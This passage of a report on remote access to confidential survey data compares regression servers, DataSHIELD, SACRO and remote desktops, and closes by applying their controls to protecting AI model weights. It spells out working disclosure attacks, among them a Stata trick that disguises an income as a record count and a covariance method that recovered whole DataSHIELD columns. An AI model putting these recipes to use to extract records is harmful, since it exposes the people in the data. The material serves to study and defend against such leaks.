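For the four younger people, z is between about 0.03 and 0.06, but for the 63-year-old it is 1,000. A regression line has to pass almost exactly through a point that far from the others, so it predicts an income of 410 at z = 1,000. Gomatam and colleagues proposed five rules against indicators and transformations of this kind.

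| Rule | Cost to the analyst |
|---|---|
| Age, race, sex and other identifying variables may not be outcomes | Usually small, since researchers mostly use them as predictors |
| An indicator must cover at least three records, and their outcomes must not all be the same | No separate estimates for very small groups |
| Users may not split a continuous variable into categories | No age or income bands of the user's own |
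| Users may not measure a variable's distance from a value they choose | No "years from retirement age"; logarithms and square roots remain available |
| No transformation may give a record more than a set amount of influence | The server may refuse a legitimate model because of a limit the user does not know |

The second rule requires different outcomes because the mean for three people who all earn 90,000 is exactly what each of them earns. The third serves the same purpose as the Microdata Analysis System's fixed income bands. The server can enforce the first four rules before it fits the model, but it may have to calculate the effect of a transformation on the data to enforce the last.

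O'Keefe and Good, whom Ronning quotes, proposed in 2009 that a server return no results if any category in the model contains few people. They would also limit interactions to two variables at a time and forbid any that produce a combination of categories with few people. A researcher could still ask whether the effect of education on wages differs between men and women, but not whether that difference varies by region. Ronning considers a general ban on interactions unacceptable to users, because interpreting a variable's separate effect makes no sense if that effect depends on another variable.

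Sparks, O'Keefe and colleagues (2008) restricted the output as well as the models in their system, Privacy-Preserving Analytics. According to Lucero and colleagues, the system uses robust regression, which reduces the influence of outliers. This protects people with extreme incomes but is a drawback for researchers who want to know how much those people affect the results. The system also replaces scatterplots with boxplots for groups of records and pulls in the extreme values, so users cannot see the pattern within a group. It limits the number of regressions for each outcome and the number of closely related requests. The limit on regressions is high, but a researcher who tries many versions of a model could reach it.

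Ronning, Bleninger and colleagues extended the analysis to other methods, including cluster analysis, which sorts records into similar groups, and multidimensional scaling, which draws them as points on a map. They wanted servers to block particular uses, such as indicators that pick out one firm, rather than ban whole methods. A server could also offer the same regression without that indicator. But they expected offices to need a lot of statistical expertise to check requests, and to start refusing regressions that include region or industry. If offices merged regions and industries into broad groups to avoid these refusals, researchers would again be working with something like anonymised data.

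### How dangerous regression is in practice

In *Remote data access and the risk of disclosure from linear regression*, Bleninger, Drechsler and Ronning (2011) tried such attacks on real data from the IAB Establishment Panel, a survey of German employers. They concluded that an office can easily prevent the attacks once it knows about them, but that many multivariate methods can reveal sensitive information in ways that are not obvious.

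Ritchie, who co-wrote a history of the Five Safes, argues that linear regression coefficients carry no substantive disclosure risk in realistic environments and that data holders should treat them as safe. Ritchie attributes contrary findings to institutional attitudes, to confusing poor statistics with disclosure, or to not identifying where the risk comes from.

The two positions are compatible if they concern different users. In the file of five, the risk comes from the indicator, since regressing on an indicator just compares two means. A labour economist has no reason to include an indicator for one person, and data centre staff would probably ask why it was there. But a server that checks jobs automatically has to deal with the rare user who includes one on purpose, and Ritchie's argument is less reassuring in that case.

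### Recovering a regression that the server refused

An office may want to hide a relationship between variables as well as individual values. Gomatam and colleagues give the example of a rural area where people travel far for medical treatment, so spending on cars predicts spending on health. Anyone who knew a resident's car expenses could estimate that person's medical bills, even if the resident was not in the survey.

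Refusing that one regression does not hide the relationship. For a regression with a single predictor,

covariance = coefficient × variance of the predictor

If the server returns simple regressions and variances, a user can calculate the covariance of every pair of variables and use these to calculate any larger regression, much as users of the Data Analysis System could from a correlation matrix. Requiring a minimum number of predictors in each regression does not prevent this, because a set of larger regressions also provides enough equations to solve for the covariances. To prevent exact recovery of the covariance between two variables, the server has to refuse every model that contains both, even if both are only predictors.

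The user may still be able to estimate the hidden relationship closely. Suppose wages and education each have a correlation of 0.9 with a test score. The correlation between wages and education must then lie between 0.62 and 1.

Gomatam and colleagues propose that an office measure both the risk and the usefulness of what it releases. One of their risk measures concerns a chosen group, such as the people with the highest incomes:

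risk = 1 / √(mean squared residual for the group)

The risk rises as the released regressions predict these people's values more accurately. One measure of usefulness is the R² of the best regression still available for the sensitive outcome. Risk and usefulness tend to rise together because an honest researcher and an intruder both want accurate predictions.

They tried the measures on two simulated files, each with 200 records, one sensitive outcome and nine predictors. Nine predictors allow 512 different regressions, and the server could release any combination of these, which is far too many combinations to compare. They therefore considered only the 510 releases that barred some of the predictors from appearing in a model with the sensitive outcome. In the first file, three predictors were strongly related to the outcome. With the risk limited to 0.2, which meant that intruders could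 not predict the top 5% of values to within about 5% on average, the most useful option was to bar only one of these three.

A researcher would then lose one explanatory variable and could not control for it when studying the others. The simulation also covered only one sensitive variable and allowed no transformations, which Gomatam and colleagues describe as extremely challenging to assess. They also leave open whether a server can decide each request based on everything it has already released, so the risk from combining many results remains unresolved.

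### Why reading the program is not enough

Most results can be produced in many ways, which is a more basic problem for a filter that searches a program's text than an incomplete list of words. To obtain the 63-year-old's income, a user could run the regression above, request the mean income of everyone aged 63, or subtract the total for the other four people from the total for all five. Each program uses different words, and all of those words have innocent uses.

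A program can also disguise the result.

```
keep if age == 63
expand income
count
```

In Stata, `expand income` turns each record into as many copies as its value of `income`, and `count` prints the number of records in memory. If a user has first used `keep` to leave only one person, whose income is 410, `count` prints 410. An output filter that requires at least three or even a hundred people behind each number would release this number because it looks like a sample size. An office could ban `expand` or check how many people `keep` leaves, as the German SOEPremote system did with its own version of `keep`, but a user can create copies in other ways, such as by merging files.

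No filter can correctly classify every program from its text. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will finish. If an office had a filter that could always detect whether a program would print a record, it could take any program that prints no records and add a final line that prints one. The new program would print a record exactly when the original finishes, so the filter would also reveal whether the original finishes, which Turing proved impossible.

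Ordinary jobs may still be easy to judge. The office can accept programs it recognises as safe and reject the rest, although it will reject some harmless ones. It can also run a program under a time limit and check the output instead of the program's text.

For most jobs, checking the program's text is not enough, because the text does not contain the data. The earlier LISSY program that averaged wages by education discloses a wage only if a group has a single member, and its text is the same whether or not one does. The risk can also depend on earlier results. Schouten and Cigrang, as quoted by Lucero and colleagues, doubted that a system could fully evaluate the risk of each request, partly because computers were "simply not fast enough". Lucero and colleagues conclude that a server for user-written programs may have to review some results after releasing them and rely on contracts to deter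 abuse.

Output checks can avoid part of this difficulty by counting the people in each group after the program has run, and narrow languages can avoid part of it by leaving out operations such as `expand` that disguise results. But an output check has to take into account how the program produced a number, as the 410 shows, and a narrow language may still permit harmful combinations of operations.

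### Tests of the Microdata Analysis System

The Census Bureau hired Jerome Reiter of Duke University, who co-wrote the 2004 paper on regression servers, to help write the rules for its system, and Stephen Roehrig of Carnegie Mellon University to help test them. Lucero and colleagues report that the testing led to new and modified rules, but they do not give the number of attacks tried or the share that succeeded.

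An earlier version of the system had a weakness because its random removal dropped only one or two people from each group. Suppose an intruder knows that a small region contains exactly one Korean War veteran. The intruder selects everyone in the region for one table and everyone except the veteran for another. To defeat the random removal, the intruder adds the population of a large state elsewhere to both groups and asks for tables that show the two places separately.

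If the region has 1,000 people and the state 10 million, the chance that all four dropped people (two from each group) come from the state is about 99.96%. The figures for the region are then complete in both tables, and subtracting one from the other reveals the veteran's characteristics. The intruder learns them by requesting more data, which looks less suspicious than requesting less.

The later rule about multiples of three would not stop the attack by itself, because nearly all the dropped people would still come from the state unless the system dropped far more people. So the bureau also restricted which areas users could combine. In 2011 it was still looking for stronger protection and had not yet begun testing the second prototype.

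### The test of DataSHIELD

In *Accessibility of covariance information creates vulnerability in Federated Learning frameworks*, Huth, Arruda and colleagues (2023) published a full test of DataSHIELD, which researchers were already using. Its allow list has no function that prints a record, but they showed that three harmless-looking operations were enough to recover a whole column of data: calculating a mean, calculating a covariance, and placing a column of the user's own numbers on the server.

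The method depends on the formula for the covariance. For a confidential variable x and a column y that the user supplies,

Σ xᵢyᵢ = (n − 1) × cov(x, y) + n × mean(x) × mean(y)

The server returns the covariance and the mean of x, and the user already knows y. In the file of five, suppose y is 0 for the first four people and 1 for the fifth. The mean income is 110 and the covariance is 75, so the right-hand side is 4 × 75 + 5 × 110 × 0.2 = 410. The other four incomes are multiplied by zero, so this is the fifth person's income.

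DataSHIELD would have rejected that column, because its rules require each value of a two-valued variable to occur at least three times. Huth and colleagues filled their columns with random numbers instead. Each column yields a weighted sum of all the incomes, with known weights, which alone reveals nobody's income. But in a file of 250 people, 250 different columns provide 250 equations, enough to solve for every income.

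Their test used version 6.2.0 and an artificial dataset from the DataSHIELD tutorial, spread over three servers. They tried to recover the body mass index of 250 people on the first server. The correlation between the recovered and true values was 1.0, and the largest error was 2 × 10⁻¹², near the limit of the computer's numerical precision. The time needed grew in proportion to the number of people, and almost all of it went to sending requests.

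Adding random noise to the results did not stop the attack, because users could repeat it and average out the noise. TableBuilder and microdata.no return the same noise for the same request, but this might not help here, since an attacker can send new random columns each time. Differential privacy, which limits the total information a user may obtain, did stop the attack, because the attacker reached that limit before averaging out the noise. But computing a single covariance between two variables also used up the whole allowance, so an honest researcher could not complete even a basic analysis.

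Huth and colleagues also used the method to recover data on TensorFlow Federated, a framework for computing on data held in several places. On other platforms, where users submit their own models for review, a user could include the random column in a linear regression as the predictor or outcome and calculate the covariance from the coefficient. A reviewer would see an ordinary regression unless they asked where the column came from.

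### How DataSHIELD's developers responded

Huth and colleagues notified DataSHIELD's developers of the attack three weeks before releasing the first version of their paper. The developers responded publicly in October 2022 (Avraam, Burton and colleagues, *Statement*). They accepted that the attack worked, but argued that it did not materially change the protection of data in studies with strong access agreements, which forbid users to identify people. DataSHIELD's eight thresholds, such as the minimum cell size, were meant to prevent single-step disclosure.

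A single command that discloses confidential data looks like a normal analysis in the log, so the developers change or remove any function that allows this. For example, they modified `ds.factor` after finding that it printed every value of a continuous variable. A multi-step attack uses particular functions in a particular order, and the developers believed that software could find such patterns in the logs.

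They also changed the software. According to Avraam and colleagues, version 6.3 has a default setting called "banana", which blocks eight functions that known attacks could use, including those that upload a matrix or generate random numbers. A stricter setting also blocks the functions for creating subsets and recoding variables, but this would make many ordinary analyses impossible. The default setting leaves these functions available, so users could still compare two subsets that differ by one person.

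DataSHIELD also limits the size of regression models, which can rule out useful analyses. By default, a regression may have at most about a third as many unknown parameters as there are records, so a model fitted to a hospital's 250 patients can have up to 82. Without a limit, a large enough model could reproduce every patient's outcome. *Strengths and limitations of non-disclosive data analysis*, which used VisualSHIELD to compare breast cancer models, found that some models could not be trained on DataSHIELD because they would have disclosed individual data. With full access to the data, such a model predicted survival slightly better on average than the models DataSHIELD allowed, which performed about as well as they would have with full access.

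Huth and colleagues were not satisfied with relying on agreements. They argued that if the data are safe only because the user is trustworthy, the data holders might as well pool the records in one place. This goes too far, because a system that prevents accidental disclosure and records every command still offers some protection against careless users and some deterrent to dishonest ones. But their argument is a fair objection to any claim that the software alone keeps the records secret.

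A later paper on survival analysis, *Federated Time‐to‐Event Data Analysis Using Piecewise Exponential Regression in DataSHIELD*, acknowledges that an authorised user with bad intentions may be able to recreate some records. It reports no known malicious attack of this kind and notes that the logs would identify the user. The absence of known attacks is weak evidence that none has occurred unless somebody has searched the logs for them. In 2025 Avraam and colleagues were still developing software to monitor commands and block multi-step attacks as they happened.

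### Checking results with SACRO

In the UK, secure data centres typically have two expert staff check each output, which creates a bottleneck. DARE UK's *SACRO* describes a project to relieve it with semi-automated checking. In *SACRO*, Smith, Preen and colleagues set out to automate the checking of the most common statistics across different kinds of data centre.

The software includes replacements for common commands in R, Stata and Python. According to the project's technical report, *SACRO*, these return the usual result with an assessment of its disclosure risk. A researcher who makes a table therefore learns immediately if a cell is too small, instead of waiting for a reviewer to find it. The check also runs where the data are held, so it can count the people behind a mean that would look harmless in the output. The project also covered the risks of releasing trained machine learning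 models, because many data centres lack the skills to assess those risks.

In a later update, DARE UK reports encouraging feedback from users and invites others to try the software. It is also surveying researchers about output checking and turnaround times. Such feedback can show whether the tool is convenient, but not how many unsafe results it misses. Measuring that would require a test like Huth and colleagues', in which somebody tries to get known values past the checker. The three-line program that printed 410 would be a useful test case, because a checker that counts records instead of people would find 410 copies of the same person and approve the result.

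## What researchers and data managers report about restriction and trust

The attack on DataSHIELD showed what a server can leak to a determined user, but not how restrictions affect everyone else. Offices have seldom published their users' views. The Census Bureau collected some in 2002, before it opened Advanced Query. In 2016 a group of Canadian librarians surveyed library staff, not researchers, about Statistics Canada's RTRA.

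### The trial of Advanced Query

The 82 people who tried Advanced Query came mainly from state data centres, census information centres and the bureau's regional offices. Finding census figures for other people was part of their work, so they knew the data better than most users would. They made tables for their own purposes and filled in forms rating how useful about 370 of them were. More than half of these tables fully met their purpose, and many others met it in part. Rowland puts the combined share at 90%, which leaves about 37 tables that failed altogether.

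Testers explained what had gone wrong when a table fell short, which happened mainly because of the confidentiality filters. In more than half of these cases, an area they wanted had not passed the filters. A third involved the amount of detail requested about people, and in about a fifth, the ready-made categories were too broad.

Advanced Query let users combine up to three variables for areas with at least 200 people. The output filter then tested each area separately on the mean and median number of people per cell and the share of cells with only one person, and removed any area that failed any test.

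Suppose the filter requires an average of at least five people per cell, and a county has 600 people in the sample. A table of ten occupations, two sexes and five age groups has 100 cells, so the average is six and the county passes. With ten age groups, the average falls to three and the county disappears from the table. A county with 2,000 people in the sample passes either way. Someone comparing all the counties in a state would therefore lose the least populated ones first.

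Many testers needed such figures. Two were looking for data on a small group in a small place, one to plan breast cancer screening for women aged 50 to 64 living in poverty and the other to help county courts include Hispanic residents in jury pools.

The trial probably gives a fair idea of why tables fell short, but only a rough idea of how often. Testers left more than two-thirds of their 1,186 tables unrated, and the ones they rated may have been unusually good or bad. Some of the missing figures would have been of little use anyway, because an estimate based on three people is unreliable even if it identifies nobody.

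### What Canadian libraries said about RTRA

By 2016, six years after RTRA opened, only two Canadian university libraries, those at Ottawa and Toronto, had subscribed. Stephenson, Leahey and colleagues investigated why in *Statistics Canada’s Real-Time Remote Access (RTRA) Service* (2017). Their working group, which included a member of Statistics Canada's staff, prepared and ran a survey between June and November 2016. They wrote to the data contacts at 80 institutions and received 42 valid responses, though some respondents skipped questions.

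A subscription cost $5,000 a year for two simultaneous users or $10,000 for any number. Of the 39 libraries that answered the question, 38 were not interested at that price. Some doubted that they could justify the expense for two or three researchers a year.

Programming was another obstacle. RTRA accepts only SAS, and 33 of 39 libraries had nobody who could help researchers write SAS programs. Of the 37 that answered a question about a graphical interface, 26 thought one would be useful or very important. Fifteen institutions had their own research data centre, where researchers could use the full records.

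The working group's survey helps explain why libraries did not subscribe to RTRA, but the group did not ask whether RTRA's restrictions had stopped anyone from doing an analysis. A library that cannot afford a service has little reason to find out whether its researchers would object to receiving only tables.

A University of Ottawa pilot in 2014 and 2015 provides better evidence on use. It began with two accounts and had ten by January 2015. Researchers in fields from nursing to law used RTRA to prepare grant proposals, check whether a project in a data centre would be feasible, and obtain details missing from public-use files, such as figures for federal electoral districts. Tables and other descriptive statistics were enough for most of these needs. The librarian who led the pilot wrote this account and favoured the service, but the library also paid for an unlimited subscription and cancelled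 a smaller subscription to another product.

In a trial at the University of Guelph a year earlier, library staff had spent many hours helping researchers who did not know the surveys, SAS or RTRA. A permanent service could not have kept this up. Ottawa learned from the trial, so it trained researchers before they got an account and gave them program templates to adapt. It still needed someone with SAS skills for about a quarter of a full-time job.

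### Working without sight of the records

A program that runs on a dummy file may still do the wrong thing to the real data. Filling each column of a dummy file with plausible values is easy, but keeping the columns consistent with one another is harder. *The present and future of confidential microdata access*, a report by DRAGoN, a data governance network at the University of the West of England, gives the example of a file that might contain women with testicular cancer. In an annual survey of the same people, each person's age must also rise by one every year. If a dummy file ignores this, a program that uses age to check whether two interviews belong to the same person will reject most of the file, and the researcher may spend hours looking for a mistake that does not exist.

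The opposite problem is an error in the real data that the dummy file lacks. Suppose a file of 1,000 people uses the code 999,999 for a missing income, and the documentation does not mention it. If 990 people have a mean income of 40,000 and ten have the code, the mean for the whole file is about 49,600. Anyone who could see the records would notice the ten identical values, but a user of ANDRE would not, because the system removed the maximum from the output of `means`. The mean looks ordinary, although the standard deviation of more than 95,000 should make a careful researcher suspicious.

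Rowland reports that the Australian Bureau of Statistics let users of its job server download up to 30 records, partly to help them detect outliers. The US Census Bureau also wanted researchers to find errors. Weinberg and colleagues describe skilled researchers working with the records in a data centre as the best check on the bureau's data, because the effects of its editing and coding rules become clear only during analysis. If researchers see only results, the statistical office may lose some of this free checking. Nobody appears to have counted the data errors that users of job servers missed.

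Researchers prefer to see the data. The DRAGoN report summarises a five-day online workshop in July 2021 for experts from statistical offices, central banks, international organisations and universities. Participants had noticed that when an organisation offered both a job server and a research data centre, including one reached by remote desktop, researchers clearly preferred the data centre. Participants were drawing on their own experience rather than a survey, and they added that the two routes served slightly different markets.

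Researchers who could already use Britain's remote desktop from their own desks still asked for copies of the data to keep. An office that holds confidential data therefore cannot decide how much access to give based on researchers' preferences alone.

### Two views of how far to trust researchers

The argument for a restricted server is that an office cannot know what a user intends but can decide which operations the server will perform. If no operation prints a record, even a dishonest user cannot print one. The office therefore does not have to investigate everyone who applies and can admit many more people, as microdata.no and the Data Analysis System did.

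Table servers require strict rules because no member of staff is there to consider an unusual request. The workshop participants thought that the servers needed unambiguous limits on the number of people a figure is based on, and that the data had to be less detailed as a result.

Felix Ritchie, who ran data access at the UK Office for National Statistics (ONS), argues for giving trained researchers access through a remote desktop. Ritchie's *Designing a national model for data access* starts from the premise that no system is completely safe. A skilled hacker might eventually find a flaw in the software, but would first have to pass as a genuine researcher and gain approval. Ritchie considers it naive, and sometimes counterproductive, to keep trying to remove the remaining risk by technical means.

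In this view, training that teaches researchers why a table is risky, as well as the rules, leads them to submit safer tables. Staff can clear these faster, so both sides gain from cooperating. Staff can then use judgement instead of a fixed threshold. Ritchie argues that simple thresholds restrict research and fail to protect confidentiality.

A threshold can let through disclosive tables and block safe ones. Suppose an office releases only cells with at least ten people. It would release a table showing that all twelve farmers in a district made a loss last year, which discloses something about every one of them. It would withhold a table showing that four people in a national survey didn't answer a question about their favourite season, although hardly anyone could learn anything confidential from it. A trained reviewer would probably reverse both decisions.

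The disagreement is therefore partly about exceptions. Reviewers can make them, but only have time to serve a limited number of researchers. Software can serve thousands, but someone has to anticipate each exception and write a rule for it.

Ritchie's position also depends on how well an office can select and train its users. The workshop participants noted that research data centres rely on a culture of support that many low- and middle-income countries may lack. An office without established links to universities would find it harder to tell genuine researchers from impostors.

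### The British and Danish remote desktops

The ONS opened its remote desktop, the Virtual Microdata Laboratory, in January 2004. British law restricted the business data to civil servants, so the ONS asked whether academics could become civil servants for research. A law passed in 2007 created the simpler status of Approved Researcher, for people the ONS judged "fit and proper" to use confidential data.

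All users took compulsory training. Staff checked every output, usually in less than a day, and new staff learned to do this within a month. For 2009–10, Ritchie expected about 150 researchers to work on 120 projects, at a staff cost of £400,000. This is about £3,300 per project, although the same staff also supported some of the office's own work.

The ONS combined trust with restrictions on where researchers could work. They had to use the laboratory from government offices, and the first access points outside the ONS opened in Glasgow and Belfast in 2008. According to DRAGoN, academics could not connect through their university systems until 2019. Many researchers therefore still had to travel to use the British remote desktop during its first fifteen years.

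Denmark let researchers work from their own institutions much earlier. Rowland dates the start of its service to March 2001, while DRAGoN dates the first Danish remote desktop to 2002. Statistics Denmark approved institutions for specific projects. Researchers at those institutions could work freely with the data and create new datasets, but they could not download or print records, and staff checked results before emailing them.

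Danish researchers had pressed for this freedom. A paper on the Danish system, published by the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE 2003), describes strong and continuous pressure for access to "everything". Researchers asked why there should be any restrictions, since they wanted to find patterns and had no interest in anyone's private life. This is Ritchie's argument from the user's side, but it applies only to honest users, and restrictions on operations are mainly meant to stop dishonest ones.

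Users of the Danish system may now also work from home. Statistics Denmark's *Rules for working with microdata* require them to keep the screen out of sight of anyone outside the project, including their families. The agency has no obvious way to check this, so it relies almost entirely on researchers to comply.

Both offices once supervised in person but now do so by reviewing output, which has become a bottleneck. Workshop participants reported that, in most places, the time between starting an analysis and receiving cleared results had grown, which frustrated users. The ONS was already struggling to keep up in 2009, when Ritchie expected demand to double within a year.

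### Recorded breaches and sanctions

The published record is too thin to compare deliberate misuse on remote desktops with misuse on job servers. If controls on operations were necessary, one might expect remote desktops to have the worse record. Published reports describe a few mistakes and one suspected technical flaw, but no confirmed case of a researcher deliberately taking confidential records from any of the systems described here.

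The best-documented incident was at the ONS in 2008, when somebody pointed out a potential security flaw in the Virtual Microdata Laboratory. The office closed the laboratory at once and went back to its earlier arrangements while it investigated. Ritchie criticises this decision because the laboratory, even with the flaw, was much more secure than those arrangements. He does not report that anyone exploited the flaw.

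Ritchie also acknowledges that staff had made mistakes when clearing outputs, but he doesn't say how many or what they released. He adds that, as far as the laboratory's team knew, nobody had illegally removed data. Training and better checking can reduce clearance mistakes, so this evidence somewhat supports his approach. But staff are more likely to discover their own mistakes than a theft by someone who knows how they work.

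Denmark's claim is less guarded. Rowland reported in 2003 that Statistics Denmark's remote service had produced good results with "no breaches of confidentiality", and that the office would therefore eventually replace on-site access with it. The claim can only mean that nobody had detected a breach. If five researchers had broken the rules and the office had a one-in-ten chance of noticing each case, the chance of it noticing none would be 0.9⁵, or about 59%.

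The service was also small and new. Even if the office could detect every breach, and each of the 43 authorisations had a 5% chance of leading to one, the chance of no breaches would still be about one in nine. Two years without a known breach was encouraging, but not enough to show that breaches were rare enough for a service with thousands of users.

Breaches are also harder to detect on a remote desktop than on a job server. A job server's log can record everything a user learns from it, but if a researcher reads an income on a remote desktop's screen and writes it down, the exported results won't show it. Ritchie mentions webcams and recording whole sessions as possible remedies, but prefers several complementary protections.

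A log helps only if somebody examines it. LIS publishes no count of leaks. No malicious attacks on DataSHIELD are known, but that may only be because nobody has looked for them.

Rules about sanctions are easier to find than cases in which an office applied them. Under its *Sanction rules*, Statistics Denmark may suspend a user or the user's entire institution. Researchers at Aarhus University face temporary or permanent exclusion, and the university's *Guidelines and Criteria for use of Microdata from Statistics Denmark* (2024) add that, at worst, the whole research environment may lose access. A longer Danish guide, Statistics Denmark's *Datasikkerhedsregler under mikrodataordningerne*, ends with examples of types of breach, though not every type has necessarily occurred. The office does not appear to publish how many users it has suspended.

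The risk of being suspended gives an institution a reason to supervise its researchers. sdcTools recommends that institutions also sign the contract, so that the statistical office can act against them if something goes wrong. Colleagues can notice careless behaviour that staff in another city would miss. But the risk of suspension also gives them a reason not to report it, because everyone at the institution could lose access to the data.

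The workshop participants doubted that sanctions changed behaviour much and preferred to train people beforehand. They had no measurements to support this, and any would be difficult to obtain, because an absence of punishments could mean either that sanctions deterred all offenders or that offences went undetected.

### Controls on people and operations in the same system

No office has had to choose only one of the two views. LISSY filters every program, but in 2003 its users also had to submit a research proposal, sign a contract and make a confidentiality pledge. Denmark trusts researchers to look at records but does not let them take any away. The next table shows how several systems have combined the two kinds of control.

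| System | Controls on people | Controls on operations |
|---|---|---|
| LISSY (2003) | Proposal, contract and confidentiality pledge | Filters for programs and output; no sight of the records |
| ANDRE (2003) | Approved proposal and signed affidavit | Long deny list and automatic editing of output; no sight of the records |
| Danish remote desktop | Approved institution, signed contract and threat of suspension | No downloading of records; checked results |
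| British remote desktop (2009) | Approved Researcher status and compulsory training | Access from government offices only; no copying of records; checked results |
| Data Analysis System (2003) | None | Tables and correlation matrices only, from altered data |

The Data Analysis System comes closest to relying on software alone. It didn't need controls on people because the US education centre had altered the data before anyone used them, and Rowland reports that the centre kept the details of these changes secret. The system also withheld any cell with fewer than 30 cases, ten times DataSHIELD's default minimum. An office that opens its server to everyone therefore gives up much of the detail that makes microdata valuable.

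Even a remote desktop for well-trained researchers has technical limits on what they can do by accident. Steno Diabetes Center Aarhus' *Onboarding to Statistics Denmark* tells new users that a colleague will give them a short introduction to data security. Someone who has had only a short introduction will make mistakes, and a desktop that cannot copy files to the user's computer prevents some of them.

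Every system with detailed records uses both restriction and trust, so its history cannot show which one protected the data. If LISSY has never leaked a record, its filter may have stopped the attempts, or its users may have kept their pledge and made none. To tell which, an office would have to count how many blocked programs were honest mistakes and how many were attempts to see someone's data. None of these offices has published such a count.

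## Restricting what code may do with model weights

A laboratory could let outside researchers run programs on a confidential model by combining contracts with filters, as statistical offices do. The filters would need different rules, because a single weight identifies nobody and has no value. The laboratory's main concern is that someone will collect enough weights to run a copy of the model elsewhere.

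No laboratory appears to have published a design for such a server, so the account below of how methods for survey data would apply to checkpoints is inferred from the older systems. The calculations are also inferences and use an invented model.

### The parts of a job server for weights

A checkpoint stores a model's weights in tensors, which are grids of numbers. The equivalent of a listing command is any operation that prints a tensor, saves it to a file or copies it to another computer. Each of these takes one line of code in PyTorch, a Python library for neural networks.

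Summaries are easier to recognise. An evaluation score, such as 83% correct answers on a test of 1,000 questions, describes the model in one number. Other summaries describe activations, the numbers the model calculates while it processes a text. Unlike weights, activations change from one text to the next, so a researcher might ask how strongly one part of the model responds to medical texts on average.

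| Part of a job server | For survey data | For a checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Listing | Printing records | Printing, saving or copying weight tensors |
| Summary | Mean income, regression coefficient | Evaluation score, average activation |
| Dummy file | Artificial records | Small open model of the same architecture |
| File alias | `$lu10h` on LISSY | A name that the server replaces with the checkpoint's location |
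| Output filter | Minimum number of people behind a result | Maximum number of bytes returned |
| Log | Who requested what | The same, plus the bytes that all users together have received |

A small open model can serve as a dummy file because its layers have the same names as the large model's and are connected in the same way. A researcher can test code with the small model on a laptop and find a misspelt layer name before sending the job.

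### NNsight and the National Deep Inference Fabric

The closest existing system is the US National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), though it serves another purpose. It hosts large open models so that researchers do not have to run them on their own computers. Researchers write experiments in NNsight, an extension of PyTorch, and NDIF runs them.

Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) explain in *NNsight and NDIF* why researchers needed the service. They examined 184 papers on the internal workings of AI models. Of those published since February 2023, 60.6% used models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a common test of knowledge, although much better open models were available. Size is one likely reason, since a model with 530 billion parameters (weights) needs about a terabyte of memory on specialised chips.

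The following experiment, adapted from the paper, changes three numbers inside a small version of Meta's Llama model. Here `lm` is the model and `mlp` is part of one layer.

```
with lm.trace("The truth is the", remote=True):
    mlp.input[:, -1, [394, 5490, 8929]] = 10
    out = lm.output.save()
```

NNsight records the indented lines as an intervention graph instead of running them immediately. The graph lists the operations and the connections between them, and NNsight sends it to NDIF. The server runs the model on the prompt up to the chosen layer, sets the three numbers to 10, and then continues the run. The change makes the model invert the meaning of its output, for example by producing "lie" instead of "truth". The last line marks the output with `.save()`, and NDIF returns only marked values.

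An intervention graph is more restricted than a Python program. It can contain only operations that NNsight can record. These form something like a very long allow list, which includes all 217 basic tensor operations in PyTorch. The graph also cannot contain a cycle, so a value from a late layer cannot change an earlier layer in the same pass through the model. Users can still express training loops and changes to the weights.

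Anthropic's internal system, Garçon, is less restrictive and lets researchers attach arbitrary code to a model. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues consider it unsafe for several users to share one running model this way, so each Garçon user needs a separate copy, which is expensive. On NDIF, users share the model but work on a copy of its parameters, so one researcher's changes do not affect another's experiment.

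These restrictions protect researchers from each other. They do not keep the weights secret, and NDIF has no reason to, because all the models it hosts are open for public use, according to its *Get Started*. The project's website lists access to model parameters among NNsight's features. A researcher who saved a weight tensor could have downloaded the same weights elsewhere.

NDIF has a good substitute for a dummy file: a "meta" version of the model, which has the model's structure but no weights. The researcher downloads it before sending a job, and NNsight can use it to check whether the tensors in an experiment have compatible sizes. If someone tries to add a list of 4,000 numbers to a list of 16,000, the error appears on their own computer.

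The meta version cannot show whether an experiment will find anything. A small open model can to some extent, but Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues point out that many capabilities appear only in the largest models. A program that tests for one of these might run without errors on the small model and find nothing. The meta version of a confidential model would also reveal the number and size of its layers. A laboratory that kept these secret would have to offer a structure with different sizes, and checks against that structure would miss some mistakes.

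Using NDIF also saves researchers time, whereas survey servers often slow their users down. In tests on models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters, larger models took longer to load onto the researchers' own allocation of a computing cluster. NDIF had already loaded its models, so sending it a job added a roughly constant delay. NDIF was faster for models with 3 billion parameters or more.

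Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues believe that companies could adopt their approach and still keep their parameters secret, but they did not try it on a closed model. A company would have to stop users from saving weights directly. This should be easier to check in a graph than in the text of a Python program, because the server can trace each saved value to its source. The company would also have to limit the amount of output. The model calculates activations from its weights, so a user who can choose a layer's inputs and read its outputs can learn something about that layer's weights.

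### What laboratories and institutes have published

Proposals for restricted research access came before any public system for closed models. In *Structured access for third-party research on frontier AI models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) suggested giving outside researchers "minimal sufficient access", just enough for their work, so that they could study a model without causing it to spread. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) focused more on theft than on research and urged developers to harden the interfaces through which people and software reach the weights.

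Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends that applications reach a model only through a narrow API, an interface that accepts a limited set of requests. It also recommends detecting or preventing theft at the API, partly because an attacker might reconstruct approximate weights from many outputs. A narrow API is in effect an allow list, but the paper does not specify which requests a researcher would need.

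According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI requires providers to prevent unauthorised copying of model parameters to devices they do not manage. Providers must also protect parameters in storage, including temporary storage, and while moving them between systems. An office that holds survey data would recognise these requirements, but they do not settle what a program may do with the parameters once it has access.

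*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes black-box access as typical for outside evaluators, who can send a model questions and read its answers but cannot inspect its weights or activations. It also defines clean rooms as isolated environments for analysing sensitive information. These resemble research data centres. *Developing a framework for secure third-party access to frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) recommends that security concerns should not hinder evaluations that are critical for safety.

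Ghaffary reported in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* in September 2026 that Anthropic intends to place evaluators from several organisations inside the company, with access to systems and data comparable to its employees'. This resembles the US Census Bureau's decision to swear in researchers as temporary staff, and it has the same limitation. A company can vet and supervise a few embedded evaluators, but probably not every university group that wants to test a hypothesis. A job server could give these groups more than black-box access without making them insiders.

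### Two terabytes, a megabyte at a time

A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes. Someone who extracted a megabyte of weights with each job would need two million jobs to copy it.

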